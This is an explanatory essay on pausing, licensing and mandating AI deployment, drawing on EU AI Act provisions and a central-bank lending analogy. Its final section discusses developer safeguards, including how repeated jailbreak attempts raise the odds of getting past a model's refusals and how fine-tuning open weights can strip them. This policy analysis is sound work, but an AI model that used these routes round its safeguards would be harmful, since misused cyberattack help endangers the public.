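# Restraining and mandating AI deployment: what pauses, licences and mandates can and cannot do

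## What does it mean to say that AI use can be stopped but not ordered?

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) use can be stopped but not ordered means that governments and companies can often stop or limit the use of an AI system, but have much more trouble making people put it to good use. They can hold a system back by delaying its release, refusing a permit, cutting off a customer or banning a use. They can also push a system forward by requiring a company to supply it or people to work with it. Economists describe a similar asymmetry in lending, where a central bank can cut off credit but cannot make people borrow.

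Parts of the claim that AI use can be stopped but cannot be ordered may well be false, even though it sounds like common sense. Much depends on what counts as use, who gives the order, and what "cannot" means.

### Terms

Suppose a hospital is considering software that reads chest scans and marks those that may show a tumour. Deployment means making an AI system available for use, inside or outside the developer's organisation. The company that developed the software deploys it when it gives the hospital a login, or earlier, if its own staff use it to sort scans first. Restraint is any measure that stops, delays or limits deployment or use. A hospital rule that keeps the software away from children's scans is restraint, even if the software still reads adults' scans.

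A pause is a temporary halt to training, release or use, which a developer may choose or a government may order. For example, a company might switch off its scan-reading software for a month while its engineers investigate why it missed several tumours. A licence is permission that a developer must have before deployment. The authority can refuse it, withdraw it, or grant it on conditions, such as requiring a radiologist to look at every scan as well.

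An order to go ahead with AI can bind either developers or users. A supply mandate requires a developer to provide a system or permit a use of it. For example, the health ministry might order the company to sell to the hospital, or to drop a contract term that forbids use in the emergency room. A use mandate requires people or organisations to use AI, as when the ministry orders the hospital to run every chest scan through the software. A company can fully comply with a supply mandate even if no hospital buys the system.

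Statutes define deployment differently, which causes confusion. California's SB 53 covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, which it identifies by the computation used to train them (more than 10^26 operations). The statute's text, in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), defines "deploy" as making such a model available to a third party, and deals with internal use under separate duties. A model that its developer's own engineers use every day may therefore not count as deployed in California. The European Union's AI Act is closer to the broad sense, because its definition of putting a system into service includes supply "for own use" (European Commission, *Article 3*). But the Act's "deployer" is the body that uses the system, here the hospital, and the company that developed it is the "provider". Lawyers also use "application deployers"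 for firms that build products on top of a model. Readers of a rule that binds deployers should check which meaning applies.

### Who holds which lever

Many parties are involved in getting a diagnostic system to a patient. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts them into seven groups: chip makers, cloud companies, data suppliers, model developers, application builders, online platforms and end users. Because the paper is about preventing harm, it mostly maps points where AI can be slowed or stopped. Five parties matter for the hospital.

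A developer can decline to release an AI system, release it only to a few customers, forbid certain uses, or switch off a version that runs on computers under its control. It loses most of this power if it publishes the model's learned parameters as open weights, because anyone can then download and run them, and the developer can't recall the copies.

Cloud providers rent out the computers on which most developers train and run their models. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that a provider can revoke access in real time, much as a bank freezes an account, while restrictions on chip sales take time to have an effect. Providers also already meter each customer's use for billing, so a regulator would need little new monitoring. But revoking cloud access would not stop a hospital that runs the software on its own machines, and a developer under heavy supervision may move to a provider in another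 country. An official with broad authority to cut companies off could also use it against firms that the governing party dislikes.

Governments have the broadest powers to stop AI use. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. The difference between the last two matters to the hospital, because withdrawal keeps the system from reaching new buyers, while recall takes it out of service where it is already running. For high-risk systems, on which the AI Act places heavy duties without banning them, the grounds for action can be procedural. The European Commission's *Article 83* covers defects such as a missing declaration of conformity or absent technical documents. If the provider does not fix them in the time allowed, the national authority can restrict, prohibit,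 recall or withdraw the system without anyone having to show that a patient was harmed.

The buying organisation can refuse to buy an AI system, or buy it and later stop using it. The European Commission's *Article 26* sometimes requires it to stop. A hospital, for example, must suspend its use of a high-risk system and tell the provider and the authority if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives a start date for this duty of 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on which annex of the Act makes the system high-risk.

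The doctor is the last person who can stop an AI system from being used. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to build high-risk systems so that the human overseer can decide not to use them in a particular situation, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them with a button or something similar. But a doctor may never use these powers. The same article mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output without enough scrutiny, and critics of human oversight, whose case Curl and Rozenshtein find compelling, worry that people will simply rubber-stamp what the software proposes.

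All five parties can refuse, but far fewer can make someone else agree. A government may try to compel companies and hospitals, and a hospital may try to compel its own staff, but a developer cannot force a hospital to buy its system, and a doctor cannot force a developer to sell one.

### Three senses of "cannot"

Saying that AI use "cannot" be ordered often means that the person who wants to give the order has no legal power to do so. For example, Article 93 of the Act lets the Commission seek compliance with the Act, measures to reduce a risk, or the restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model, but it does not let the Commission make a provider offer a model that the provider would rather withhold. Other laws, such as those on procurement or defence, may include a power to compel supply.

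The claim that AI use can be stopped but not ordered looks weak if it means that governments lack the legal power to order it. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and human-rights groups, says on its page *“Hard” Governance in AI Deployment* that governments have so far mandated AI use more often than they have restricted it. The page gives examples but no count, and the examples are rules that require online platforms to detect and remove content with automated tools, which is very different from requiring a hospital to use AI. Still, they are enough to show that some governments have the power to order AI use.

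"Cannot" may also mean that a government has the legal power to act but lacks the practical means. A ministry may have the right to ban a diagnostic model but be unable to find the clinics that have already downloaded it. It may also have the right to order a hospital to run the software, but the hospital's scanners may be too old to connect to it, or nobody on the night shift may know how it works. Both the practical and legal senses apply to stopping AI use as much as to ordering it.

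The remaining sense, which applies mainly to ordering, is that everyone obeys and no good comes of it. The hospital might run each scan through the software, file the result and carry on as before. This is nominal compliance, which means meeting the letter of a mandate without producing the intended benefit. Or the doctors might follow the software when it is wrong about the kind of patient this hospital sees. A ban on a harmful use achieves most of its purpose when the use ends, but an order to use something well depends on the attention and judgement of the people who carry it out. An inspector can check the log of scans far more easily than that attention and judgement. If use cannot be ordered, this is probably the main reason.

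### Consents in a chain

There is also an argument from simple probability. Suppose that patients benefit only if all five holders agree: the developer sells, the cloud provider hosts, the regulator permits, the hospital buys and the doctor acts on the output. Suppose each agrees with a probability of 90%, and that no decision affects another. The chance that all five agree is then

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59.

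Every party is well disposed, and the plan still fails about four times in ten. Someone who wants to stop it needs only one of the five refusals. (The 90% is an assumption to show the mechanism. Nobody measured it.)

This reasoning comes from the study of public administration. Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky examined why a federal economic-development programme in Oakland, California, achieved so little. According to the Contemporary Thinkers page on their book *Implementation*, they treated it as a series of decision points, each of which needed a clearance and could end the programme, and calculated that the odds of success drop sharply as clearances multiply, even in near-ideal conditions. The table gives the chance that every step in a series succeeds.

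| Number of links | Each holds 90% of the time | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 77% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 36% | 82% |

The 59% figure is too low for many cases, because real consents are rarely independent and refusals are rarely final. If each party that refuses will reconsider once, with the same 90% chance of agreeing, each party's overall chance of agreeing rises to 99%, and the chance that all five agree rises to 95%. If one company is both developer and cloud provider, as Google can be, two consents may shrink to one, and the chance of getting all four is 66%. A hospital that sees its neighbours sign up may also find it easier to sign. But the parties can change their minds later. If all five must consent again in the second year, each with a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that the hospital is still using the system is 35%.

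In this calculation, an order makes a party's probable consent certain. A supply mandate that binds the developer raises the probability that every party consents from 59% to 66%. If a government gives its own permission and successfully orders the developer, the cloud provider and the hospital to go along, only the doctor's consent remains uncertain, and the probability rises to 90%. The chain argument therefore does not by itself show that use cannot be ordered, and if anything it shows that a government with enough power could order nearly all of it. The multiplication leaves out whether the orders are lawful, whether the parties can carry them out, and whether requiring a doctor to open the software improves anyone's treatment when Article 14 still leaves the doctor free to ignore it.

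### Suppliers side by side

The software might instead be harmful, for example because it misses tumours in women. If five rival companies sell versions with the same fault, a government must stop all five to end the harm. If it has a 90% chance of stopping each company, independently of the others, its chance of stopping all five is 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one company is still selling.

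Restraint is easy when AI use needs the consent of several parties in a chain, because any one of them can stop it by refusing. If the same number of parties are substitutes for one another, restraint is hard because it has to cover all of them. Use or harm that continues through other suppliers, places or channels after one has been restrained is called leakage.

The 41% chance that at least one company escapes the ban matters more when customers can easily switch suppliers. On average, half a company out of five escapes. If each company serves its own hospitals and those hospitals cannot switch, the ban removes nine-tenths of the harm on average, which few regulators would call a failure. But if every hospital can switch within a week to a company that escaped, one such company may be enough to keep nearly all of the harm going. Open weights are an extreme version of this problem, since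 everyone who holds a copy is a possible supplier.

A government can sometimes get around this problem by restricting a supplier that all the rivals depend on. Curl and Rozenshtein report that NVIDIA has 80 to 95% of the market for AI chip design, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of advanced chips, and that ASML alone supplies the extreme-ultraviolet machines that the leading chip factories use. If five software companies depend on one chip maker, a regulator can reach all five by restricting that maker's chips. But such a restriction is imprecise, because it affects faulty tumour detectors, good ones and weapons programmes alike. It also encourages buyers to develop alternatives, so the rivals may stop depending on the same supplier.

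Substitutes do little to make beneficial use more likely. If the hospital can choose among five vendors of a sound product, each again 90% likely to sell, it will almost certainly find a willing one. But it still needs the other four consents, so the overall chance of use rises only from 59% to 66%, the same as under a supply mandate. Competition among developers and an order to a developer both make supply more likely, but neither makes the doctor more likely to agree.

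### The two halves of the claim

One half of the claim is that developers, governments and others in a position to intervene can stop or limit the use of an AI system when they decide to. The announcement of a pause or ban is poor evidence for this. Better evidence would show that use fell and did not reappear at a rival, abroad or on private copies. Cases in which a determined authority shut down one supplier but the same use continued elsewhere would count against this half of the claim.

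The other half of the proposition is that nobody can reliably order beneficial use. It is supported when people refuse to obey a mandate, or when they obey and patients end up no better off. A mandate that people obeyed, and that left them better off than they would have been without it, is evidence against it, and a handful of such mandates in ordinary conditions would seriously weaken it. The proposition can also fail without either half being wholly wrong, because it claims that stopping is easier than ordering, and stopping may prove about as hard once enough suppliers exist.

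## Why can a central bank stop lending but not force it, and does the comparison fit AI?

Economists say a central bank can hold back lending but cannot force it, just as a person can pull a toy with a string but cannot push it. The evidence for this asymmetry is more mixed than the image's popularity suggests, and some of the conditions behind it do not hold for AI.

### Where the phrase comes from

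In March 1935, during the Great Depression, Congress was considering a bill to give more power to the board of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. A congressman asked the board's head, Marriner Eccles, what he would do with that power. Eccles answered that under present circumstances he could do very little. "You mean you cannot push a string," said T. Alan Goldsborough of Maryland, and Eccles called that a good way to put it. The House Committee on Banking and Currency's *Banking Act of 1935* (1935), the printed record of the hearings, records the exchange. Later writers changed the phrase to "push on a string."

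Probably neither Goldsborough nor the economist John Maynard Keynes invented the phrase, since a medical book of 1910 uses it to describe exhausted arm muscles. People often credit it to Keynes, as Joseph Stiglitz did in a 2008 newspaper column. Paul Samuelson included the idea in his textbook *Economics* (1948), where he wrote that the Federal Reserve can encourage banks to expand credit but cannot compel them "without taking drastic action".

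Moments after the exchange about the string, Eccles told the committee that cheap money might stop deflation, a general fall in prices. But he doubted that it could bring about a recovery. He was much more confident about curbing a boom, which he said the Federal Reserve could do very effectively.

The bill made some actions compulsory and left others voluntary. The Federal Reserve has twelve regional banks, and Eccles wanted a central committee to be able to make all twelve buy government bonds, because he thought no monetary policy could work if each bank could opt out. But he also told Congress that the bill gave the board no power to make the regional banks lend to commercial banks. Officials could therefore order the creation of money for banks to lend, but the lending still depended on people who could refuse.

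### How reserves limit lending

A commercial bank makes a loan by adding the sum to the borrower's account. When the borrower spends the money, it often ends up in an account at another bank. The first bank must then pay the second in reserves, which are cash and the balances banks hold at the central bank. US law in 1935 also required many banks to keep minimum reserves against customers' deposits.

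Suppose banks must hold reserves of at least 10% of deposits, and every loan becomes a deposit of the same size somewhere in the banking system. Banks with reserves of 10 can hold loans of up to 100. If the central bank sells government bonds, the buyers pay from their bank accounts, and their banks transfer reserves to the central bank. Once reserves fall to 6, the banks can hold loans of only 60, a level they reach by refusing new loans and not renewing old ones. The central bank does not need their agreement, because commercial banks cannot create reserves themselves.

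To make credit easier, the central bank buys bonds and pays for them with new reserves. Reserves of 14 would support loans of 140. But a bank will make another loan only if it expects the borrower to repay, and a shopkeeper will take one only if she expects enough sales to cover the interest. If businesses want loans of only 100, the extra 4 of reserves stays in the banks' accounts and, as Samuelson describes it, the banks have just swapped bonds for idle cash.

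American banks were in roughly this position in 1935. In *Banking Act of 1935*, Eccles says they held over $2 billion more in reserves than the law required. Congressman Clyde Williams asked whether raising the excess to $5 billion would induce people to borrow, and Eccles doubted it. Interest rates on safe short-term loans were already close to zero, so extra reserves could hardly lower them further. But he also said the idle $2 billion could support a great inflation once recovery began and businesses wanted loans again.

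The level of interest rates matters because easier credit can also increase the demand for loans. When a bank lowers its rate from 8% to 5%, some projects become worth borrowing for. Easing credit fails to increase lending only when cheaper loans stop attracting new borrowers, or when rates can fall no further. In ordinary times, a central bank that makes credit easier may well get more lending.

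### The short-side rule

Economists have a simple formula for this. Under the short-side rule, the quantity traded in a voluntary exchange is the smaller of what sellers offer and what buyers want:

quantity = min(supply, demand).

Suppose businesses want to borrow 100, and banks would lend as much as the central bank allows. The central bank's limit is then a ceiling on the supply of loans.

| Ceiling | Demand | Loans made | What limits lending |
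|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | Ceiling |
| 60 | 100 | 60 | Ceiling |
| 80 | 100 | 80 | Ceiling |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | Both |
| 140 | 100 | 100 | Demand |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | Demand |

If banks would lend 100 without a ceiling, a ceiling of 60 cuts lending to 60, but a ceiling of 140 leaves it at 100. The central bank can therefore use the ceiling to set lending anywhere from 0 to 100, but no higher.

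The table also shows that loosening a limit often works. Raising the ceiling from 60 to 80 adds 20 to lending, exactly as much as lowering it from 80 to 60 removes. Tightening sometimes does nothing, as when cutting the ceiling from 200 to 140 leaves lending at 100. Changes in either direction affect lending when the ceiling is below demand, but have little effect when it is well above. Only when the ceiling is at or close to the level of demand does a small change have different effects in the two directions. It is therefore too simple to say that restraint works and encouragement does not.

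Totals can be misleading when supply is in the wrong place. Suppose businesses in one town want loans totalling 80 and businesses in another want 20, while the banks in each town can lend 50. Supply and demand both add up to 100, which suggests that every business can get its loan. But if businesses borrow only in their own town, the first town gets 50 and the second gets 20, for a total of 70.

The rule assumes that both sides are free to refuse, so it cannot show that orders fail. It says what happens without them.

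### Does easing really do less than tightening?

Economists have tested whether the economy responds more strongly to tightening than to easing, and whether policy of either kind works less well in a recession. The two effects are easy to confuse because central banks usually ease during recessions. If a rate cut in a recession achieves little, the reason may be that easing is weaker than tightening or that both are weaker in a recession.

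James Cover used quarterly US data from 1947 to 1987 to test whether output responds differently to positive and negative shocks to the money supply. He estimated how the money supply normally behaves and treated the movements that his equation failed to predict as shocks. In *Asymmetric Effects of Positive and Negative Money-Supply Shocks* (1992), he reported that only negative shocks affected output, which closely fits the string metaphor. If that is right, swings in the money supply reduce output even when they average out to zero, because the surpluses don't make up for the shortfalls. Cover concluded that the Federal Reserve could raise the growth of output just by making the money supply less erratic.

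More recent work looks at interest rates. The Federal Reserve tends to cut them when it expects trouble, so a weak economy after a cut may reflect the trouble and not the cut. Joshua Angrist, Òscar Jordà and Guido Kuersteiner deal with this in *Semiparametric Estimates of Monetary Policy Effects* (2018) by estimating how likely each decision was, using the prices of interest-rate futures on the day before the announcement, past policy and some economic data. They then give more weight to less expected decisions. A cut with an estimated probability of 20% counts five times (1 ÷ 0.2), while one with a probability of 80% counts 1.25 times. They estimate the effect of a cut as the difference between the weighted average of outcomes after cuts and the weighted average when the rate stayed the same, and they do the same for rises.

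Angrist and colleagues found that tightening slowed economic activity, reducing employment and, to a lesser extent, inflation. Easing had weaker effects. The researchers repeated the analysis on data ending in mid-2005, on data running through 2010, and on the later years alone, and each time found that easing had limited power.

The method assumes that, after controlling for market expectations and its other variables, nothing else that influenced the Federal Reserve's decisions also affected the economy. Its inventors call this assumption strong. If officials cut rates because they had seen bad news that traders had not, the economy would do badly after the cut, and the cut would look weaker than it was. But good news that only officials had seen would make rate rises look weaker in the same way. The problem could therefore explain the difference between cuts and rises only if the officials'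 private news was mostly bad.

In *Pushing on a string*, Tenreyro and Thwaites (2016) tested whether monetary policy affects the economy differently in booms and recessions. They used policy changes that the Federal Reserve's own forecasts did not explain. Policy was less powerful in recessions, especially in its effect on business investment and on durable goods such as cars, which people often buy on credit. The difference depended on how fast the economy was growing, not on how much of its capacity was idle. Tenreyro and Thwaites also found that tightening had more effect than easing. But tightening had not been more common in booms, so the direction of policy could not explain why it was less powerful in recessions.

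Their main result fits the short-side rule fairly well, perhaps better than Cover's does. In a slump, demand for loans may be far below what banks could lend, so raising or lowering the ceiling slightly should have little effect. In a boom, when many businesses want loans and the ceiling binds, either change should matter. But Tenreyro and Thwaites also found some evidence that government budgets had worked against monetary policy in recessions and reinforced it in booms, so budgets may explain some of the weakness of monetary policy in recessions that people blame on reluctant borrowers.

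These studies disagree about how weak easing is. Cover's results suggest that it has no effect. In the 2013 working paper of *Semiparametric Estimates of Monetary Policy Effects*, Angrist and his colleagues described the Federal Reserve's power to stimulate as "much more limited". The published article describes the responses as "less pronounced", which leaves room for easing to have some effect. The results also depend on how economists measure policy. When Ravn and Sola, in *Asymmetric effects of monetary policy in the United States*, used a narrow definition of money, they could not rule out that positive and negative shocks have equal effects. When they used the Federal Reserve's main interest rate, only small negative shocks affected activity. The string comparison doesn't explain why a small pull would work better than a large one. Ravn and Sola explain it by the fact that changing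 prices costs firms money. After a small shock, firms may leave their prices alone and produce less, while a large shock makes it worth changing prices.

Tightening can affect output more than easing does even when people are willing to borrow. If easy money persuades people to borrow and spend when factories are already busy, firms will raise their prices and produce little more. When spending falls, the same firms will cut production. Karras and Stokes (1999), in *Why are the effects of money-supply shocks asymmetric?*, built a model to separate this explanation from unwillingness to borrow, using prices, consumption and investment as well as output. Prices help to distinguish the two because, after easing, they should rise if factories are busy but hardly move if nobody borrows.

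In the United States, easing has probably had less effect than tightening on average, and both have probably had less effect in recessions. This is a weaker claim than the metaphor makes, and none of the evidence here shows that a central bank can never increase lending.

### Credit controls in 1980

The United States tried a more direct form of restraint in 1980, after consumer prices rose by 13.3% in 1979. President Jimmy Carter authorised the Federal Reserve to control credit under a 1969 law. The law did not let him order the Fed to do so, so even this restraint depended on the board's consent. His Treasury secretary had pointed this out in 1979 and told him the board would need persuading.

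Part of the programme was voluntary. Baughman (1980), writing to bankers as president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, told them it would need their "wholehearted cooperation". The programme also made it costlier for lenders to expand credit-card lending, but only above its past peak. Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, later said that he and his colleagues knew this limit would have no direct effect for months. They announced it in March, when card use was well below the peak it reached each November and December.

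The short-side rule implies that a limit above demand changes nothing, but after credit controls were imposed in 1980 the economy, in Volcker's words, "fell like a rock". Kling, in *forgotten macroeconomic history*, quotes the interview in which Volcker described people cutting up their credit cards and sending the pieces to the president as a patriotic duty. Sales of cars and mobile homes dropped. Schreft (1990), in *Credit controls*, argues that unforeseen effects of the controls made the 1980 recession more severe. The Federal Reserve removed the controls in July, and the recession ended that month, but interest rates had also fallen by then, so the removal may not be the only reason it ended.

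The rule leaves out the effect a limit can have on demand. If the ceiling is 140 and demand is 100, lending should be 100. But if the announcement convinces people that borrowing is unpatriotic or risky, demand may fall to 70 and lending with it, so the central bank ends up restraining lending much more than it meant to.

Borrowing can rise before a credit limit takes effect. In 1978 a White House aide, Orin Kramer, warned that public talk of credit controls would make companies borrow early, for fear that they could not borrow later. He also doubted that limits on banks would work when department stores offered credit too. So a government that plans a restraint may first see a rush to act before it takes effect, and then either a shift to suppliers it doesn't cover or a collapse in demand, depending on how the public reacts.

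### Orders to lend, and governments that borrow

Forcing banks to lend can work if they are willing to lend less than businesses want to borrow. If businesses want loans of 100 but banks will lend only 70, an order to lend 90 can raise lending to 90, because businesses already want the extra 20.

Banks may turn away willing borrowers even when nobody limits their reserves. Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss explained why in 1981. If a bank with too many applicants raised its interest rate, it would drive away the careful borrowers first, leaving people who hope one big success will cover the cost and cannot repay if it fails. The bank may earn more by keeping its rate unchanged and refusing some applicants.

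Many governments require banks to lend part of their money to groups such as small firms or farmers, a policy called directed lending. The economists Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo studied India's programme and found that the ordered credit raised firms' output, because the firms had wanted to borrow more than banks would lend them. This is good evidence against the broad claim that nobody can order lending, but not against Eccles, who was talking about a depression in which banks had money to spare and, as he saw it, few people would borrow more of it. If Congress had ordered banks to lend in 1935, the banks would have had to find borrowers among people who did not want loans or whom they did not expect to repay.

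When private borrowers are reluctant, a government can also borrow and spend the money itself, as Eccles favoured. In *Banking Act of 1935*, a congressman asks him whether the plan is for the government to go into debt to prime the pump, then pay off the deficit from taxes once business recovers, and Eccles says yes. He wanted taxes to rise once private lending had grown and most people had work, so that government debt would shrink as private debt grew.

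In terms of the short-side rule, the government adds its own demand for loans to that of businesses. If businesses want to borrow 100 and banks could lend 140, the government can borrow the remaining 40. The state as a whole can therefore increase lending even when the central bank cannot. No shopkeeper is forced to borrow, but she may choose to once road builders on government wages start buying from her.

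### Fitting the parts to AI

The hospital that is considering software to read chest scans corresponds to the borrower. The rest of the comparison looks like this.

| Credit | AI |
|---|---|
| Central bank | Government, or a developer that controls access |
| Limit on reserves | Limit on release, on licences or on permitted uses |
| Commercial bank | Company that sells the software |
| Borrower | Hospital |
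| Loan | Use of the software |
| Idle reserves | Permitted use that nobody takes up |

Suppose hospitals want to run 100,000 scans a year through the software. If the regulator permits only 60,000, they run 60,000, but if it permits 140,000, they still run 100,000. The 40,000 permitted scans they don't run are like a bank's idle reserves.

There are good reasons to expect demand for AI to fall short of what is possible. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, models an economy in which AI spreads quickly, and separates what AI can do from what firms actually have it do. Before a firm hands a task to AI, it has to connect the system to its other software, check the output, settle who is liable for mistakes and reorganise the work. At the midpoint of Chen's assumptions, AI could eventually do 60% of all tasks, and firms would use it for 80% of those:

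0.60 × 0.80 = 0.48.

Firms would therefore use AI for about half of all tasks. The 60% excludes tasks that the law reserves for humans, so regulators could not close the gap of 12 percentage points by relaxing those laws. Chen chose these numbers for a stress test of the economy rather than measuring them, so they illustrate the gap but do not establish its size.

Averages may hide the problem that the two towns had. A software company might have plenty of capacity while a rural hospital goes without, because nobody has adapted the product to its old scanners. Total supply then exceeds total demand, but nobody sells what the hospital needs.

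### Sellers who want to sell

In a depression, a bank may prefer to keep its reserves, because a loan that the borrower never repays is worse than no loan. Most AI companies, by contrast, have already paid to develop their systems, so they can usually earn money from another customer as long as the price covers the cost of running the software. An order to sell to a hospital would therefore often require a company to do what it is already trying to do.

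There are exceptions, such as when a developer withholds a system because it seems dangerous, or refuses to allow its use in emergency rooms for fear of lawsuits. These cases resemble that of the Indian firms that wanted more credit than banks would give them. If hospitals want the system and the seller is the only obstacle, an order to supply it could increase use.

Eager sellers can also increase demand by cutting prices, offering free trials, sending engineers to install the product, or building it into software that the hospital already has. A bank can do less, because it cannot give loans away and a borrower in a slump may not want one at any interest rate. Demand for AI is therefore probably easier to raise than demand for credit was in 1935, although companies have to persuade people to use AI and cannot order them to.

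Businesses borrow less in a slump, but they may want more AI. In Chen's model, falling sales squeeze profits, and firms respond by replacing workers with AI faster. Real firms might not do this, since a firm in trouble may also cancel its software projects. If they did replace workers faster, demand for AI could be highest when demand for loans is lowest, and for a reason that has little to do with benefiting anyone outside the firm.

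### Suppliers beyond the ceiling

A central bank can restrain lending because it controls something that every bank in the country needs and cannot produce. No government has such control over AI, because hospitals can buy it from abroad and chip restrictions are imprecise.

Even in banking, control was incomplete. Eccles complained to Congress in 1935 that about 7,000 state banks were outside the Federal Reserve System. He said that having a substantial part of banking outside the system reduced its control over money. A law already required these banks to join if they wanted to keep their deposit insurance, and he proposed relaxing the entry conditions so that they could comply.

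A small addition to the short-side rule can account for leakage. Let C be the ceiling on the restrained suppliers and D the total demand, with D larger than C. Let L be the share of unserved customers who find another supplier. Total use is then

C + L × (D − C).

If demand is 100, a ceiling of 60 leaves 40 unmet. If none of that unmet demand moves to a substitute, total use is 60. If half of it does, total use is 80. If all of it does, total use is 100, and the restraint has only changed who makes the sales. A government that counts only regulated companies' sales will see 60 in all three cases.

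### Releases that cannot be undone

Loans come due, so when a bank stops making new ones, its old ones gradually disappear as borrowers repay them. A central bank that has allowed too much lending can therefore reverse its mistake, though doing so may cause a recession.

A developer can withdraw software that runs on its own computers even faster, but downloaded copies of open weights do not expire. If hospitals run 30 of their 100 units of use on private copies, banning the developer's service still leaves those 30. Past releases therefore set a minimum level of use that a later restraint cannot easily reduce.

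Timing therefore matters more than it does in credit. A central bank that is unsure whether lending is excessive can wait for another quarter's figures and then tighten. If a developer publishes a model and learns three months later that it is dangerous, it may be too late to do much. The comparison with lending overstates how well late restraint would work for such a model.

### Uses that differ in value

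A central bank trying to slow inflation cares mostly about total lending and does not need to know what each loan pays for. In the late 1970s, the debate about credit controls was partly about whether the government should distinguish between uses of credit. Some officials wanted to single out consumer credit, while Alan Greenspan, then a private economist, told the Senate that rationing credit by regulation would probably send it to the wrong places.

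With AI, the total tells us much less. Suppose that people make 100 uses of a system, of which 80 bring a benefit of 1 each and 20 do harm of 3 each. The net benefit is

80 × 1 − 20 × 3 = 20.

A government now imposes a ceiling of 60 uses. If the ceiling removes good and bad uses in proportion, 48 good ones and 12 bad ones remain, and the net benefit falls to 12. If it removes all 20 bad uses first, the 60 that remain are all good, and the net benefit rises to 60. But careful hospitals may obey the rule while people with bad intentions find a way around it, leaving 40 good uses and 20 bad ones, for a net loss of 20.

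In each of these cases, the ceiling changes the quantity exactly as the short-side rule predicts. Whether it does any good depends on which uses it stops. For a government that wants to prevent harm, a narrow rule that stops 20 harmful uses is better than a broad one that stops 40 uses of all kinds, though the narrow rule may be harder to enforce.

The difference in value also makes forced use of AI less promising than forced lending. A business can spend a loan it was forced to take on whatever it needs most, but a hospital required to run unwanted software cannot exchange the results for nurses or new scanners.

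### What the comparison predicts

If the comparison holds, a restraint will reduce use only when people want more than it allows. If a regulator permits 140,000 scans a year and hospitals want 100,000, the limit has no effect this year. But demand for a new technology can grow. If it rises by 25% a year, hospitals will want 125,000 scans next year and about 156,000 the year after, when the same limit will start to reduce use. The experience of 1980 suggests, however, that announcing a limit may reduce demand even when people want less than the limit allows.

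Lifting a restraint should increase use only up to the level of demand. If the regulator raises its limit from 60,000 scans to 140,000, hospitals will run 40,000 more, and raising the limit further will add none. This gives a rough test of what was limiting use. If use rises soon after a restraint ends, but not in comparable places where nothing changed, the restraint was probably an obstacle. If use stays flat, the obstacle was more likely the price, the old scanners or the doctors' doubts, none of which a regulator can remove by permitting more scans.

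## Can a developer stop or limit its own system?

A developer can switch off an AI system that runs only on its own computers, but most of the measures developers use are milder. They restrict who can use a system, what it will do for them, and when it is released. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused training twice in 2026 and scrapped a planned release, so there is now a record of how such measures begin and end.

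### Control over a hosted model

When a hospital uses a hosted model, its software sends each question over the internet to computers that the developer owns or rents. The model's weights stay on those computers, and only the answer travels back. The developer can therefore decline any request, cut off the customer, answer with an older version of the model, or shut the model down for everybody. It does not need the hospital's permission, though losing access would disrupt a hospital that has reorganised its night shift around the software.

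The simplest way for a developer to limit its own system is to turn away customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI temporarily stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September. OpenAI was short of computing power and wanted to preserve capacity for existing subscribers, but a developer worried about safety could do the same.

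Developers also publish usage policies, which are contract terms that list what customers may not do with a model. If a developer forbids the use of its chatbot for emergency diagnosis, a doctor can still type in a patient's symptoms and get an answer. The policy lets the developer close the hospital's account afterwards, and it may shift the blame if something goes wrong. But it prevents the use only if the hospital obeys it or the developer notices the breach.

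A developer can go further and train the model to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra, released in early September 2026, because Astra is good enough at finding security flaws to be dangerous in the wrong hands. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

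That is a large improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds would be

1 − 0.915^20 = 0.83.

Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one trick may refuse all similar ones, so 83% is probably too high for someone who keeps trying similar tricks. Still, the calculation shows why a developer wouldn't want to rely on refusals alone. A developer that hosts its model doesn't have to, because it can see when 20 suspicious requests come from one account. OpenAI also runs separate programs that check for misuse and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk.

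A developer can also limit when people get access to a system by releasing it in stages. OpenAI planned to make Astra widely available but give its most advanced cybersecurity abilities only to a small group of testers at first. A programme called Daybreak Blue would then extend those abilities to more people who defend computer systems. If the testers encounter problems, the developer can decide not to extend access further.

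These measures also get in the way of legitimate users. OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt harmless work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity. When few requests are harmful, even checks with a low error rate can stop more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose customers send a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the checks stop 90% of the harmful requests and only 1% of the rest. They would stop 900 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones, or about 11 harmless requests for every harmful one.

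### What the developer gives up with open weights

Publishing a model's weights removes almost all of these controls. Users download a file and run it on private machines, so the developer never receives their requests. The developer has no accounts to close and no record of what people ask. Programs that check for misuse run only if the user installs them.

A model's trained refusals are part of its weights, so they remain when the weights are copied. But people who have the weights can weaken or remove the refusals by training the model further. The usage policy remains as a licence that the developer can enforce in court against anyone it can identify, so it is more likely to deter a hospital than a criminal.

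A developer that changes its mind after publishing a model's weights can take the file off its website, which stops new downloads there but doesn't affect existing copies. It can still hold back the next version. Because publishing can't be undone, a cautious developer might host a model for some months first and publish the weights later if nothing alarming happens.

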